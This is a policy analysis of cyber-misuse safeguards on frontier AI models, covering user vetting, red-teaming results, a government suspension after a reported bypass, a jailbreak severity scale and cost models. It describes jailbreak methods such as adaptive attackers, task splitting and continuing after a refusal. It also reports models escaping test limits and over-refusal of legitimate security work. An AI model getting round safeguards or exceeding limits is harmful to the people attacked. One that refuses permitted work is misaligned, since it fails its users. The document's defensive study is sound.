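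Stronger logins don't stop an approved user who wants to misuse the model or let somebody else in. Anthropic requires background checks for its upper levels and limits the number of users. If 1 person in 1,000 would let an outsider in, as in the earlier Glasswing example, an organisation with 75 users has about a 7% chance of at least one leak. Across 100 such organisations, a leak is practically certain. Limiting the number of users can make a leak easier to trace, but it can't prevent leaks in a large scheme.

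### Honest users who lose control

An approved user with good intentions can still do damage by running a powerful agent carelessly. OpenAI lets some outside testers run its models with lowered safeguards. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two testing partners in which a model's activity spread beyond the intended limits of a test. OpenAI had good reason to trust these partners, and checking their identity again would not have revealed the weakness in their test set-ups.

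OpenAI now advises Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments and to use a setting in its coding tool that reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out. Anthropic requires Red Team applicants to control what their systems can send over the internet. But applicants attest to these controls themselves, and a careless organisation may sincerely believe that its controls work when they don't.

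### Real credentials, hidden purpose

Anthropic's evidence rules make simple forgery harder, because the company prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public register, and a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A small testing firm without accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and can show a document from a recent job. But a patient criminal group could set up a real company that meets all these conditions.

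An honest tester can also turn dishonest after approval. The only remedy is to monitor approved users, so Anthropic makes data retention a condition of the programme. The 30-day retention that applies to Fable also covers Mythos models by default, and Anthropic's staff can review conversations that its automated systems flag. OpenAI's trusted access likewise doesn't include zero data retention, under which the developer stores nothing. Both companies therefore rely partly on catching misuse after it has begun, which may be soon enough to stop a long campaign but too late if the criminal needed only one exploit.

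### When OpenAI withdrew access

After Daybreak Blue launched in August, some individual users complained on OpenAI's forum that their access had disappeared. OpenAI has confirmed the withdrawals and says that it corrected a technical issue in its verification process, removed access from the affected accounts and regards this as its own error. The forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* included a notice for a "limited set" of users to verify again. Neither OpenAI's explanation nor the notice suggests that the company was punishing anyone for their research.

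It isn't clear whether the old process approved people it should have rejected or OpenAI's system lost track of valid approvals. If the correction included removing accounts, the first explanation is probably right, and those people had been using a model without its outer filters.

In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user says they lost access after more than a month, verified again as instructed and were then found ineligible. Support staff said they couldn't restore the earlier approval or change the new result. Another user, in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, mentions a no-appeals policy. Outsiders can't check whether either user qualified, but a security team that depends on such a model should plan for losing access halfway through a job.

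Approved users can also lose access for routine reasons. OpenAI may end an individual's access if their account no longer has a qualifying hardware key. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

### Waiting, surveillance and exclusion

Even a two-day wait is too long for a hospital that applies in the middle of an attack. Getting Red Team Access currently takes at least two weeks, and customers who use Mythos through another company's cloud wait about five business days longer. A hospital therefore has to apply before it knows it will need the model.

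Users give up privacy when they show a passport, and again when they describe their work to the model. An engineer testing the weaknesses of the hospital's servers gives the model a detailed account of them, which may stay in Anthropic's records. Anyone who broke into those records would find instructions for attacking the hospital. Anthropic is developing an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs the automated monitoring on data that the customer stores. Until it is ready, customers who already have an exemption from data retention can keep it. That protects their secrets but gives Anthropic less evidence if one of them misuses the model.

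Anthropic lets independent researchers apply only for Defense Access, whatever their experience. OpenAI says both Daybreak levels are open to approved individuals, which is better for a skilled researcher without an employer.

Applicants outside the US face additional obstacles. According to an October version of its programme rules, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel them to hand over access. It also reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Anthropic can use passports to establish applicants' nationality, which it couldn't establish for its ordinary users in June 2026. But an honest engineer may be unable to get access because of a government they have no influence over.

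### Who chooses the defenders?

Supporters of verification see it as a solution to the dual-use problem, because a developer that knows who is asking no longer has to guess the user's intent from the text. Critics reply that whoever does the vetting still has to guess. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Cybersecurity companies compete on the quality of their tools, so deciding who gets access gives an AI company considerable power over which of them succeed.

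OpenAI says it doesn't want this power. In April it promised objective criteria, and Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But judging how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity overall is hardly objective, and doing so favours large firms. Axios reported that by August, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the companies that could build OpenAI's models into their security products.

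Both AI companies also sell security products, so they may be vetting their own competitors. Anthropic runs its Claude Security product on Mythos 5.2, while other firms can't yet apply to use the programme's models in products that let customers prompt the model. This restriction has a sound safety reason, since Anthropic wouldn't have vetted those customers, but it also protects Anthropic's product. A rejected competitor has no independent body to appeal to.

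The critics are right that vetting leaves the two kinds of error in place. It still improves on judging text alone, because no classifier could extract an employer's name or a professional record from the engineer's request. Developers could also leave more of the judgement to bodies that don't sell AI. Anthropic already does this when it accepts an accreditation from CHECK or from CREST, another body that accredits testing firms. It could do the same for independent researchers by accepting their professional certificates, which now count towards Red Team Access only when an organisation applies.

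## Testing the safeguards and judging a reported bypass

Most users never apply for vetting, so a developer relies on filters and refusal training to keep them from using a model's dangerous abilities. The developer tests these safeguards before release by attacking them and paying other people to do the same.

### Who attacks the safeguards

The simplest test uses jailbreaks that are already public. One outside partner tried 30 of them on Fable 5, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model didn't comply with any harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits or evading defences. This suggests that the safeguards work against people who copy a jailbreak from a website, but it is much weaker evidence that they work against people who write their own. Each request was also a single message with no follow-up, so the test didn't cover longer conversations.

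In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), researchers made hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on the two models and had three other models check every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request hardly ever worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use their own adaptive attackers. Anthropic's is a language model without safeguards that plays the part of a human tester. It can call the guarded model up to 400 times. When the filter blocks it, it is notified and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Software checks whether the attacker has reached each task's goal inside a sealed practice environment, so nobody has to judge whether an answer was dangerous. A developer can compare models by running the same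 attacker on each new one, but it may miss attacks that a person would find.

In a bug bounty, the developer pays outsiders who find a jailbreak. This attracts people with many different approaches. But a criminal who finds a good jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, so a bounty mostly measures what people who are willing to report jailbreaks can find for the money offered.

Contracted red teams work more systematically, and some of them see more than an attacker would. OpenAI says the four private firms that tested GPT-6 Astra could tell which stage of the safeguards had blocked each request. That saves a lot of guessing, so they can probably do in an hour what would take an ordinary attacker several.

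Government evaluators can get the most access. OpenAI gave the UK's AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with some of their guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections during the tests so that AISI could attack the others separately. A government institute also doesn't earn money from the release, so its favorable results are more credible.

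AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Digital Today reports that finding it took about six hours. The result proves that a universal jailbreak exists, which a failed search can't rule out, and shows roughly how much effort a skilled team needs to find one.

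### Results for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Fable 5's bug bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. AISI's result should probably count for more than the trial's length suggests, because its team had done this kind of testing before.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported results from three outside firms:

| Tester | Test | Result |
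|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, aimed at known flaws | No universal jailbreak; four exploits, each with a weaker model's help |
| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 manual and automated prompts | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan, code | 24 files, each with a known flaw | The model found flaws and in some cases showed how to trigger them, but wrote no working exploit |
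| Gray Swan, questions | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful answers to 2 dual-use questions |

Gray Swan used an automated attacker it had trained partly on techniques from its public jailbreaking contests. The attacker got only 2 answers out of 200, neither to an openly harmful question, which is a strong result for the safeguards.

The results also depend on what Anthropic forbids. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks, and Anthropic dismissed one because the model had only found and patched a flaw, which the rules for Fable 5.1 allow. The same goes for the flaws that Gray Swan's attacker found. Under the stricter rules for Fable 5 in June, a tester might well have reported some of these as successful jailbreaks, so a developer can lower its jailbreak count by permitting more.

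Anthropic's automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. The company had changed the tasks since its June test, so it ran the new ones on both models. It found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for either, and describes getting past the safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible. But "critical" is a demanding standard. Anthropic's example is a universal jailbreak that is easy to find and to turn into an attack, on a model that gives a lot of uplift.

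### Results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tested Astra together with its filters in three ways. It first retried jailbreaks that had worked on earlier models, and none of the cyber jailbreaks produced an exploit that counted on ExploitBench. It then tried systematic variations on known attacks, which produced no exploits there either. Finally, it searched for new methods and found jailbreaks, which it says it has since addressed.

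OpenAI's attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies during much of this work. Outsiders can't, so they would have taken far longer to find some of those jailbreaks, but they might still have found them.

The four private firms then found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI first checks whether a jailbreak unlocks something that its policy forbids. If it does, OpenAI measures how much worse the jailbreak makes the model at writing exploits, first on a few ExploitBench tasks and then on the whole test. Measuring this is sensible because a jailbreak that badly impairs the model isn't much use to a criminal. However, the firms' result doesn't rule out jailbreaks that fall short of these criteria.

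A model can also score well against jailbreaks because it refuses too readily. GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in the family, refused 87.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher robustness scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well.

These results don't show whether Astra or Fable 5.1 is harder to jailbreak, because the two companies set different tasks, gave their testers different access and defined success differently.

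### What 1,000 hours without a jailbreak can prove

Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at random, and that one takes them *T* hours of work on average. The chance that they find none in *h* hours is

*P* = e^(−*h*/*T*)

For 1,000 hours of testing, this gives:

| True average time to find one | Chance that 1,000 hours find none |
|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.005% |
| 330 hours | 5% |
| 1,000 hours | 37% |
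| 10,000 hours | 90% |

If finding a jailbreak took 100 hours on average, the testers would almost certainly have found one. An average below about 330 hours is unlikely by the usual 5% standard. But the test can't rule out an average of 1,000 hours, because at that average more than a third of such tests would find nothing. No amount of unsuccessful searching can distinguish a jailbreak that takes an extremely long time to find from one that doesn't exist.

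So a failed search sets a rough minimum on what an attack costs. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, 330 hours comes to $33,000. That would deter a teenager and most petty criminals, but a ransomware gang that expects to earn millions could afford it, and so could any government. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours give a much lower minimum of about 25 hours.

Even this minimum applies only to attackers who resemble the testers. AISI needed about six hours for GPT-5.5, and other teams might have needed hundreds. Similarly, nobody in Anthropic's paid programme found a universal jailbreak for its earlier filter on weapons questions, but outside experts later did. Automation may also lower the cost of each hour of searching, since an attacker can rent computers to search all night.

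Also, only the first person to find a jailbreak has to do the work of discovering it. If that person publishes it, everyone else can use it until the developer notices and blocks it. A developer therefore needs a way to hear about jailbreaks quickly after release, however many hours it spent testing. In June 2026, Anthropic heard about one through the US government.

### The suspension of June 2026

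Anthropic launched Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Amazon researchers then found they could prompt it to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon, though a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about the finding on the Thursday evening, and that at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company had told the government several times about the planned release and the government hadn't objected.

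On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unexplained "national security threat". At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter imposing export controls on the two models.

The controls barred every foreign national from using either model, even inside the US. According to Tom's Hardware, this included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 went offline at about 10 p.m., three days after its launch.

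#### The government's concern

Bove (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government wouldn't have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access when it found out. An official said the administration didn't consider other companies' models a national security threat because they weren't above the level Mythos had set.

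That last point answers the objection that the government left weaker models alone even though they could do the same things. Officials were apparently worried about the capabilities behind Fable 5's safeguards. If somebody could get past the safeguards in one place within three days, they might soon get past them somewhere more important.

#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic told officials that the bypass was relatively simple, that it worked on other models and that it didn't reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. The company tested this over the next two weeks and reports that its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

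Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking the questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and called the government's response "way out of line" with the report. She isn't entirely independent, because Anthropic chose to show her the report, but unlike most commentators, she had seen the evidence.

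#### The new classifier

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group, which Bove describes as more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, which Anthropic knew about when it trained the classifier. A different technique might succeed much more often.

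The new classifier also mistakenly flagged more routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for these false alarms, although they affected far more people than the bypass did. Like the safety margin, the extra blocking inconvenienced programmers so that fewer risky requests would get through.

Researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that reports their view fairly, the government's own testers thought the old safeguards were already good enough, and the retraining did more to end the dispute than to improve security.

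Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. A person familiar with the events told Axios that the episode had created "a de-facto licensing regime". That may be an exaggeration, but after losing its main product for nearly three weeks, Anthropic will surely ask the government before its next launch.

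### A jailbreak that Anthropic disputed

Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public.

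The company also said this wasn't a real jailbreak. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, but the separate classifiers were still working. In the company's view, a real jailbreak would have to get past the classifiers too and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

Anthropic's point about harm is good if its description of the answers is right. Its definition of a jailbreak is less convincing. The company trains its models to refuse, so someone who talks a model out of refusing has defeated one of its safeguards, even if the next one holds. If nothing counted as a jailbreak until every layer failed, it would also be hard to report a weakness early. By 30 June, Anthropic was using broader language itself, and described the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported up to then as minor.

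### A scale for severity

Software companies have long rated flaws with a shared standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Nothing similar existed for jailbreaks, so in June Amazon, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate this one's severity. Anthropic has since published a draft scale, which it is working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

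| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools or models can do the same | Expert-level work, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many tasks does it work? | A single flaw | Many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
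| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain, the first axis, depends on whether the answers would help a security expert, while ease of weaponization, the third, depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. A jailbreak can therefore require great skill at prompting and still produce answers that would help only a beginner.

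The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level, and may then raise it but not lower it. The assessor might raise it if the model had revealed a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, even if the technique rarely worked. Another reason would be that the developer had no quick way to block the technique. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms the severity.

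If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the assessor stops there and rates it CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is.

### The same jailbreak in 2021 and today

For example, if a jailbreak had got a model to find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, Anthropic would rate the jailbreak above CJS-0. Today the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain and rate as CJS-0.

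A severity rating therefore needs a date, because it can fall as other tools improve. It can also rise if a developer puts a stronger model behind the same filter, since a technique that got nothing special out of the old model may get something dangerous out of the new one. Developers would need to rescore old jailbreaks at each release, which is a good reason for OpenAI to retry them, as it does.

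The rule also has a weakness. Whoever scores capability gain has to know what all the other tools can do, and a developer has an interest in finding that those tools can do a lot. It would be better if a government institute made that comparison, at least in disputed cases.

### Scoring the Amazon bypass

According to Anthropic's evidence, weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit demonstration, so the bypass scores zero for capability gain and is rated CJS-0.

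A critic could dispute the zero. Anthropic compared the models on the flaws in Amazon's report. That shows those answers gave an attacker nothing new, but not what the technique would have got from Fable 5 on harder software. Opus 4.8 found fewer flaws than Fable 5's underlying model on the OSS-Fuzz test, so a technique that unlocked the search for flaws in general would sometimes have let Fable 5 find one that Opus 4.8 missed. Finding a flaw is also easier when somebody already knows it is there, and Anthropic didn't say how many attempts or hints it gave the weaker models.

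If capability gain is above zero, the other three axes count, and Anthropic's defence of the model starts to work against it:

- **Breadth.** The technique found several flaws, so it scores above the minimum, but it produced an exploit for only one of them.
- **Ease of weaponization.** Anthropic called the bypass relatively simple, and Moussouris said it consisted of ordinary questions. Both descriptions suggest a high score for getting the answers, though an attacker would still have to turn most of the flaws into exploits.
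- **Discoverability.** Amazon took its report to the government and didn't need to publish it for others to find the same thing. If ordinary questions were enough, many users would have come across the technique by accident, which means a score at or near the maximum.

Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4, and the critic gives 1 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 3 for ease and 4 for discoverability. The total is 10 out of 16. By Anthropic's reasoning, capability gain is 0 and the other axes don't count, so the jailbreak rates 0. A one-point disagreement on one axis can therefore move a jailbreak from the bottom of the scale to around the middle. A rating scale meant to settle arguments between companies and governments shouldn't be so sensitive to the score that is hardest to measure.

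The evidence still favours a low rating. Fable 5's underlying model mainly helps an attacker by writing exploits, and Haiku 4.5 could also write the only exploit in Amazon's report. A score of 1 for capability gain is arguable, but nothing that Amazon, Anthropic or the government has made public supports a higher one. Trying the technique on flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find would settle the question, and should take days rather than weeks.

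The government could fairly answer that its main worry was what the technique showed about the filter, which the scale's four axes don't measure because they cover only the harm that one technique can do. A harmless bypass three days after launch might be a sign that harmful ones would follow. That suspicion was reasonable on 12 June and would have justified urgent testing. It was a weaker reason to order the model taken away from everyone, including defenders, while Kimi K2.7 and the other models that could find the same flaws stayed on sale.

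Anthropic soon relaxed its rules, letting users look for flaws in source code with Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in September. Anyone who repeated Amazon's search on a program's source code could now find the flaws without a bypass, and would need one only to get the exploit.

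## Choosing and combining the three

A bypass like Amazon's does less harm when the developer has other safeguards behind the one that failed. The safeguards a developer needs depend on the attackers it expects, because refusal training, routing and withholding each fail against different attackers.

### Who gets past each option

| | Refusal training | Routing to a weaker model | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
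| Casual misusers | Stops most of them, because they give up when the model declines. A copied jailbreak or a lucky rewording gets through. | Stops nearly all of them, because a copied jailbreak rarely fools a separate classifier too. They still get whatever the fallback model will tell them. | Stops all of them, because they have no other way to get such a model. This lasts until somebody releases one. |
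| Skilled criminals | Slows them down. They get through by searching for a new jailbreak or splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces. | Stops most requests for the difficult steps. Split tasks and the occasional universal jailbreak get through, because each request can look harmless. | Stops nearly all of them until a rival's model catches up, and nobody after that. |
| State-backed groups | Stops very little, because they can pay people to look for jailbreaks for months. | Makes their work slower and riskier. A long search for jailbreaks gets through, and so does a front company that passes vetting. | Stops those that can't steal the model, recruit an insider or build their own. |
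| Legitimate users | Lose answers that look dangerous, even for lawful work, and keep the rest. | Lose the strong model's help on flagged requests, including some harmless ones, but get a weaker answer. | Lose the whole model unless the developer chooses them. |

In an emergency, the losses in the last row can weaken security. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions to analyse. Commey recounts that they first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands and exploit code. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own hardware. A hospital in the same position might lack the hardware or anyone who knows how to run a model on it.

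### A thousand would-be attackers

The difference between the options depends on how many attackers of each kind there are. All the figures in this comparison are invented. Suppose a new model has 1,000 would-be attackers: 900 novices, 90 skilled criminals and 10 well-resourced groups. The table shows how often each option fails against them and, in brackets, how many attackers get the model's full help.

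| | Refusal | Routing | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 novices | 10% (90) | 1% (9) | 0% (0) |
| 90 skilled criminals | 50% (45) | 10% (9) | 0% (0) |
| 10 well-resourced groups | 90% (9) | 50% (5) | 10% (1) |
| Total with full help | 144 | 23 | 1 |

Refusal stops nine in ten novices, but novices still make up most of the 144 because there are so many of them. The figure of 1 for withholding applies only until a rival catches up.

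Now suppose the model would have a million legitimate users. Refusal affects 10,000 of them, who each lose $200 a year because the model won't do part of their work. Routing affects 50,000, since developers flag more freely when the penalty is mild, but a weaker answer costs each of them only $50 a year. Withholding costs each of the million users $100 a year, the value of the new model over the old one. The total yearly losses are $2 million for refusal, $2.5 million for routing and $100 million for withholding.

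The total cost of an option is

(attackers with full help × damage per attacker) + users' losses

| Damage per attacker per year | Refusal | Routing | Withholding | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2.1 million | $2.5 million | $100 million | Refusal |
| $100,000 | $16.4 million | $4.8 million | $100.1 million | Routing |
| $10 million | $1,442 million | $232.5 million | $110 million | Withholding |

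Routing becomes cheaper than refusal when damage per attacker exceeds about $4,100, and withholding becomes cheaper than routing at about $4.4 million. With these figures, routing is best for most ordinary cybercrime, and withholding is best when a single attacker could do exceptional damage, as with a biological weapon.

A developer won't necessarily choose the best option for society. It loses sales when it withholds a model, while the damage from an attack mostly falls on other people, so it may release too much. Commey points out that a developer may also release too little, because restricted access can protect its revenue and keep customers dependent on it.

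### When the ranking changes

#### Damage by different attackers

The calculation treats all attackers alike, but a state agency can do far more damage than a novice. Suppose novices and skilled criminals each do $100,000 of damage. Withholding then beats routing only if each well-resourced group does more than about $24 million of damage, because withholding's advantage comes mostly from stopping four more of these groups than routing does. These groups are the most likely to find a substitute, so this advantage may be the first to disappear.

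#### The catch-up date

Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards after three months. For the other nine months of the year, all 1,000 attackers can get full help from that model, whatever the first developer does. If the first developer keeps withholding for the whole year, it gets a quarter of the benefit at the full cost, so withholding beats routing only when the damage exceeds $17.7 million per attacker. If it stops withholding the day the rival's model comes out, the cost also falls to a quarter and the cutoff returns to $4.4 million. The longer the developer takes to notice the release, the longer it bears the cost of withholding without the benefit.

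In Commey's simulations, faster catch-up also made withholding less attractive. Controlled access was the best policy in 25.3% of cases when sophisticated adversaries were slowest to find substitutes and in 12.9% when they were fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse mattered more, with controlled access best in 2.5% of cases where such misuse was lowest and 38.2% where it was highest. A developer should therefore estimate how much misuse to expect from novices as carefully as it tracks its rivals' progress.

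The calculation leaves out the repairs that defenders make before a rival catches up. If early access let them reduce the damage from every later attack by 1%, this would be worth more over the remaining nine months than the difference between routing and withholding in the first three. But a developer that uses routing can also give vetted defenders the full model, so these repairs are a stronger reason for giving defenders early access than for keeping everyone else out.

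#### The fallback's strength

The count of 23 for routing assumes that the fallback model adds nothing to what attackers already have. If the fallback gives the other 977 attackers a share *g* of the strong model's extra help, the damage is the same as if

23 + 977 × *g*

attackers had full help. This passes refusal's 144 when *g* is about 12%. A developer that routes requests to too strong a model can therefore do worse than one that simply refuses them.

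Anthropic's Firefox results show how easily this could happen. If attackers already had an unguarded model as good as Opus 4.8, an unguarded Opus 5 would help them about half as much as the model behind Fable 5.1. Routing would then do as much damage as giving about 500 attackers full help. But in practice *g* should be close to zero, because Anthropic still sends exploit requests to Opus 4.8.

### Two safeguards and one disguise

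A developer can combine refusal and routing, so that an attacker has to defeat both. This is called defence in depth, and how well it works depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same requests.

Suppose attackers disguise their requests, and that the model fails to refuse 20% of them while the classifier misses 2%. The chance that both fail is

P(classifier misses) × P(model complies, given that the classifier missed)

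If the failures are independent, the model complies with 20% of the disguised requests that the classifier misses, so both fail on 2% × 20% = 0.4%. If every disguise that fools the classifier also fools the model, both fail on 2%, and refusal training blocks none of the requests that the classifier misses. Out of 10,000 disguised requests, between 40 and 200 would get through.

Testing each safeguard separately can't show which of these is closer to the truth. The developer has to collect the requests that got past the classifier and see how many the model refuses.

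In the example with 1,000 attackers, about 10 get past both safeguards if the safeguards fail independently, and 23 do if their failures overlap completely. Nearly half of the 10 are well-resourced groups, which refusal hardly stops. Most of the gain comes from stopping novices, of whom about 1 gets through instead of 9.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, so ten safeguards protect no better than one.

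Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques for training AI systems to behave safely with seven conditions that might make such techniques fail. The three techniques easiest to add to today's models shared almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute this to the three techniques' reliance on the same basic training process. Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it highly exploratory. It also concerns systems that might cause harm themselves, so it applies only by analogy to people who misuse a model.

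If a developer trains its model and its classifier on the same collection of jailbreaks, written from the same policy, a new way of disguising a request could fool both. OpenAI tried to avoid this with GPT-6 Astra by training the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards".

Separate training can't solve every shared failure. If an attacker splits a task into pieces that each look harmless, even a perfectly trained model and classifier will both let them through. Probes that read the model's activations may also be less independent of the model than they seem, because a disguise that keeps the model from recognising danger could change those activations too. So far, though, Anthropic's probe and its separate classifier have tended to make different mistakes.

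Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable technique can be more useful than a better one if it fails in different circumstances. Suppose a developer already has a classifier that misses 2% of disguised requests. A second classifier that misses the same requests adds nothing. An identity check that wrongly passes 10% of criminals is much less accurate, but if its mistakes don't depend on how requests are worded, it and the first classifier together let through only 0.2%.

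When the model and the classifier make independent mistakes, the combination is stronger against attackers but also blocks more harmless requests from legitimate users. If each blocks 1% of harmless requests, together they block 1% when they make the same mistakes and almost 2% when their mistakes are independent.

### GPT-6 Astra: a combined launch

OpenAI used versions of all three options when it released Astra in September 2026. After the four-week delay, it gave access first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, on 3 September. Paying ChatGPT users and API developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI could notice an absurd false positive within a few days, but that is probably too little time to discover a patient attacker.

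The version for the general public blocks exploit creation and is meant for defensive work such as secure code review, as Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported. Suppose the hospital's engineer asks it for a working exploit. OpenAI's system card describes several safeguards that the request has to pass:

1. Astra has learned to refuse such requests, and usually does.
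2. In higher-risk settings, classifiers read Astra's activations as it writes. If they detect possible harm, the system stops sending text to the user while another check decides whether to continue.
3. In every conversation, fast classifiers check whether the subject is cybersecurity or biology. If any of them flags it, a specially trained "safety reasoner" works out what kind of threat the answer poses and blocks high-risk ones.
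4. If an account keeps asking for such things, OpenAI can watch it more closely, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or ban the account.

At the third step, Anthropic would have a weaker model answer, while OpenAI's card describes a block. The difference matters little to the engineer, because the obvious fallback, GPT-5.6 Sol, rarely writes exploits with its normal safeguards either. It matters more to a programmer whose harmless request the filter flags by mistake, since a fallback would at least give them an answer.

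If OpenAI added a fallback model, it would have to keep that model's own filter. On Irregular's tests with real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Without a filter on Sol, an attacker would still succeed about 40% as often as with Astra.

For vetted users with Daybreak Blue, Astra writes most of the proof-of-concept exploits that defenders need and completes 76.9% of red-teaming tasks, compared with 7.4% by default. But it completes only 3.5% of OpenAI's advanced requests, such as those for chains of exploits. OpenAI can therefore be strict with the public and still help defenders who apply and qualify.

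The combination covers the different attackers reasonably well. Refusals stop most novices, and the classifiers and account checks hinder skilled criminals. A state might prefer to steal the model, which none of these safeguards would prevent, so OpenAI also encrypts Astra's saved parameters and restricts access to them.

Split tasks remain the weakest point. OpenAI's threat analysis includes people who combine permitted steps across conversations, accounts and products. Two days before the launch, OpenAI said it had widened what its monitors can see for high-risk users. But an attacker who spreads the work over several new accounts may not look high-risk in any of them.

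### Kimi K3.1 Pro: safeguards for an open-weight model

A developer that publishes its model's parameters gives up filters, routing and account checks, and keeps only whatever safeguards it built in during training.

Refusals are a poor substitute. When the UK and US governments' AI institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploit development, even though nobody had retrained it, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

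Moonshot tried a different approach with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. It had found hacking material in both the text for the middle stage of training and the reinforcement learning tasks. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed this material from both and kept the general coding material. In principle this is harder to undo than a refusal, because an attacker has to teach the model something new instead of just getting it to stop refusing.

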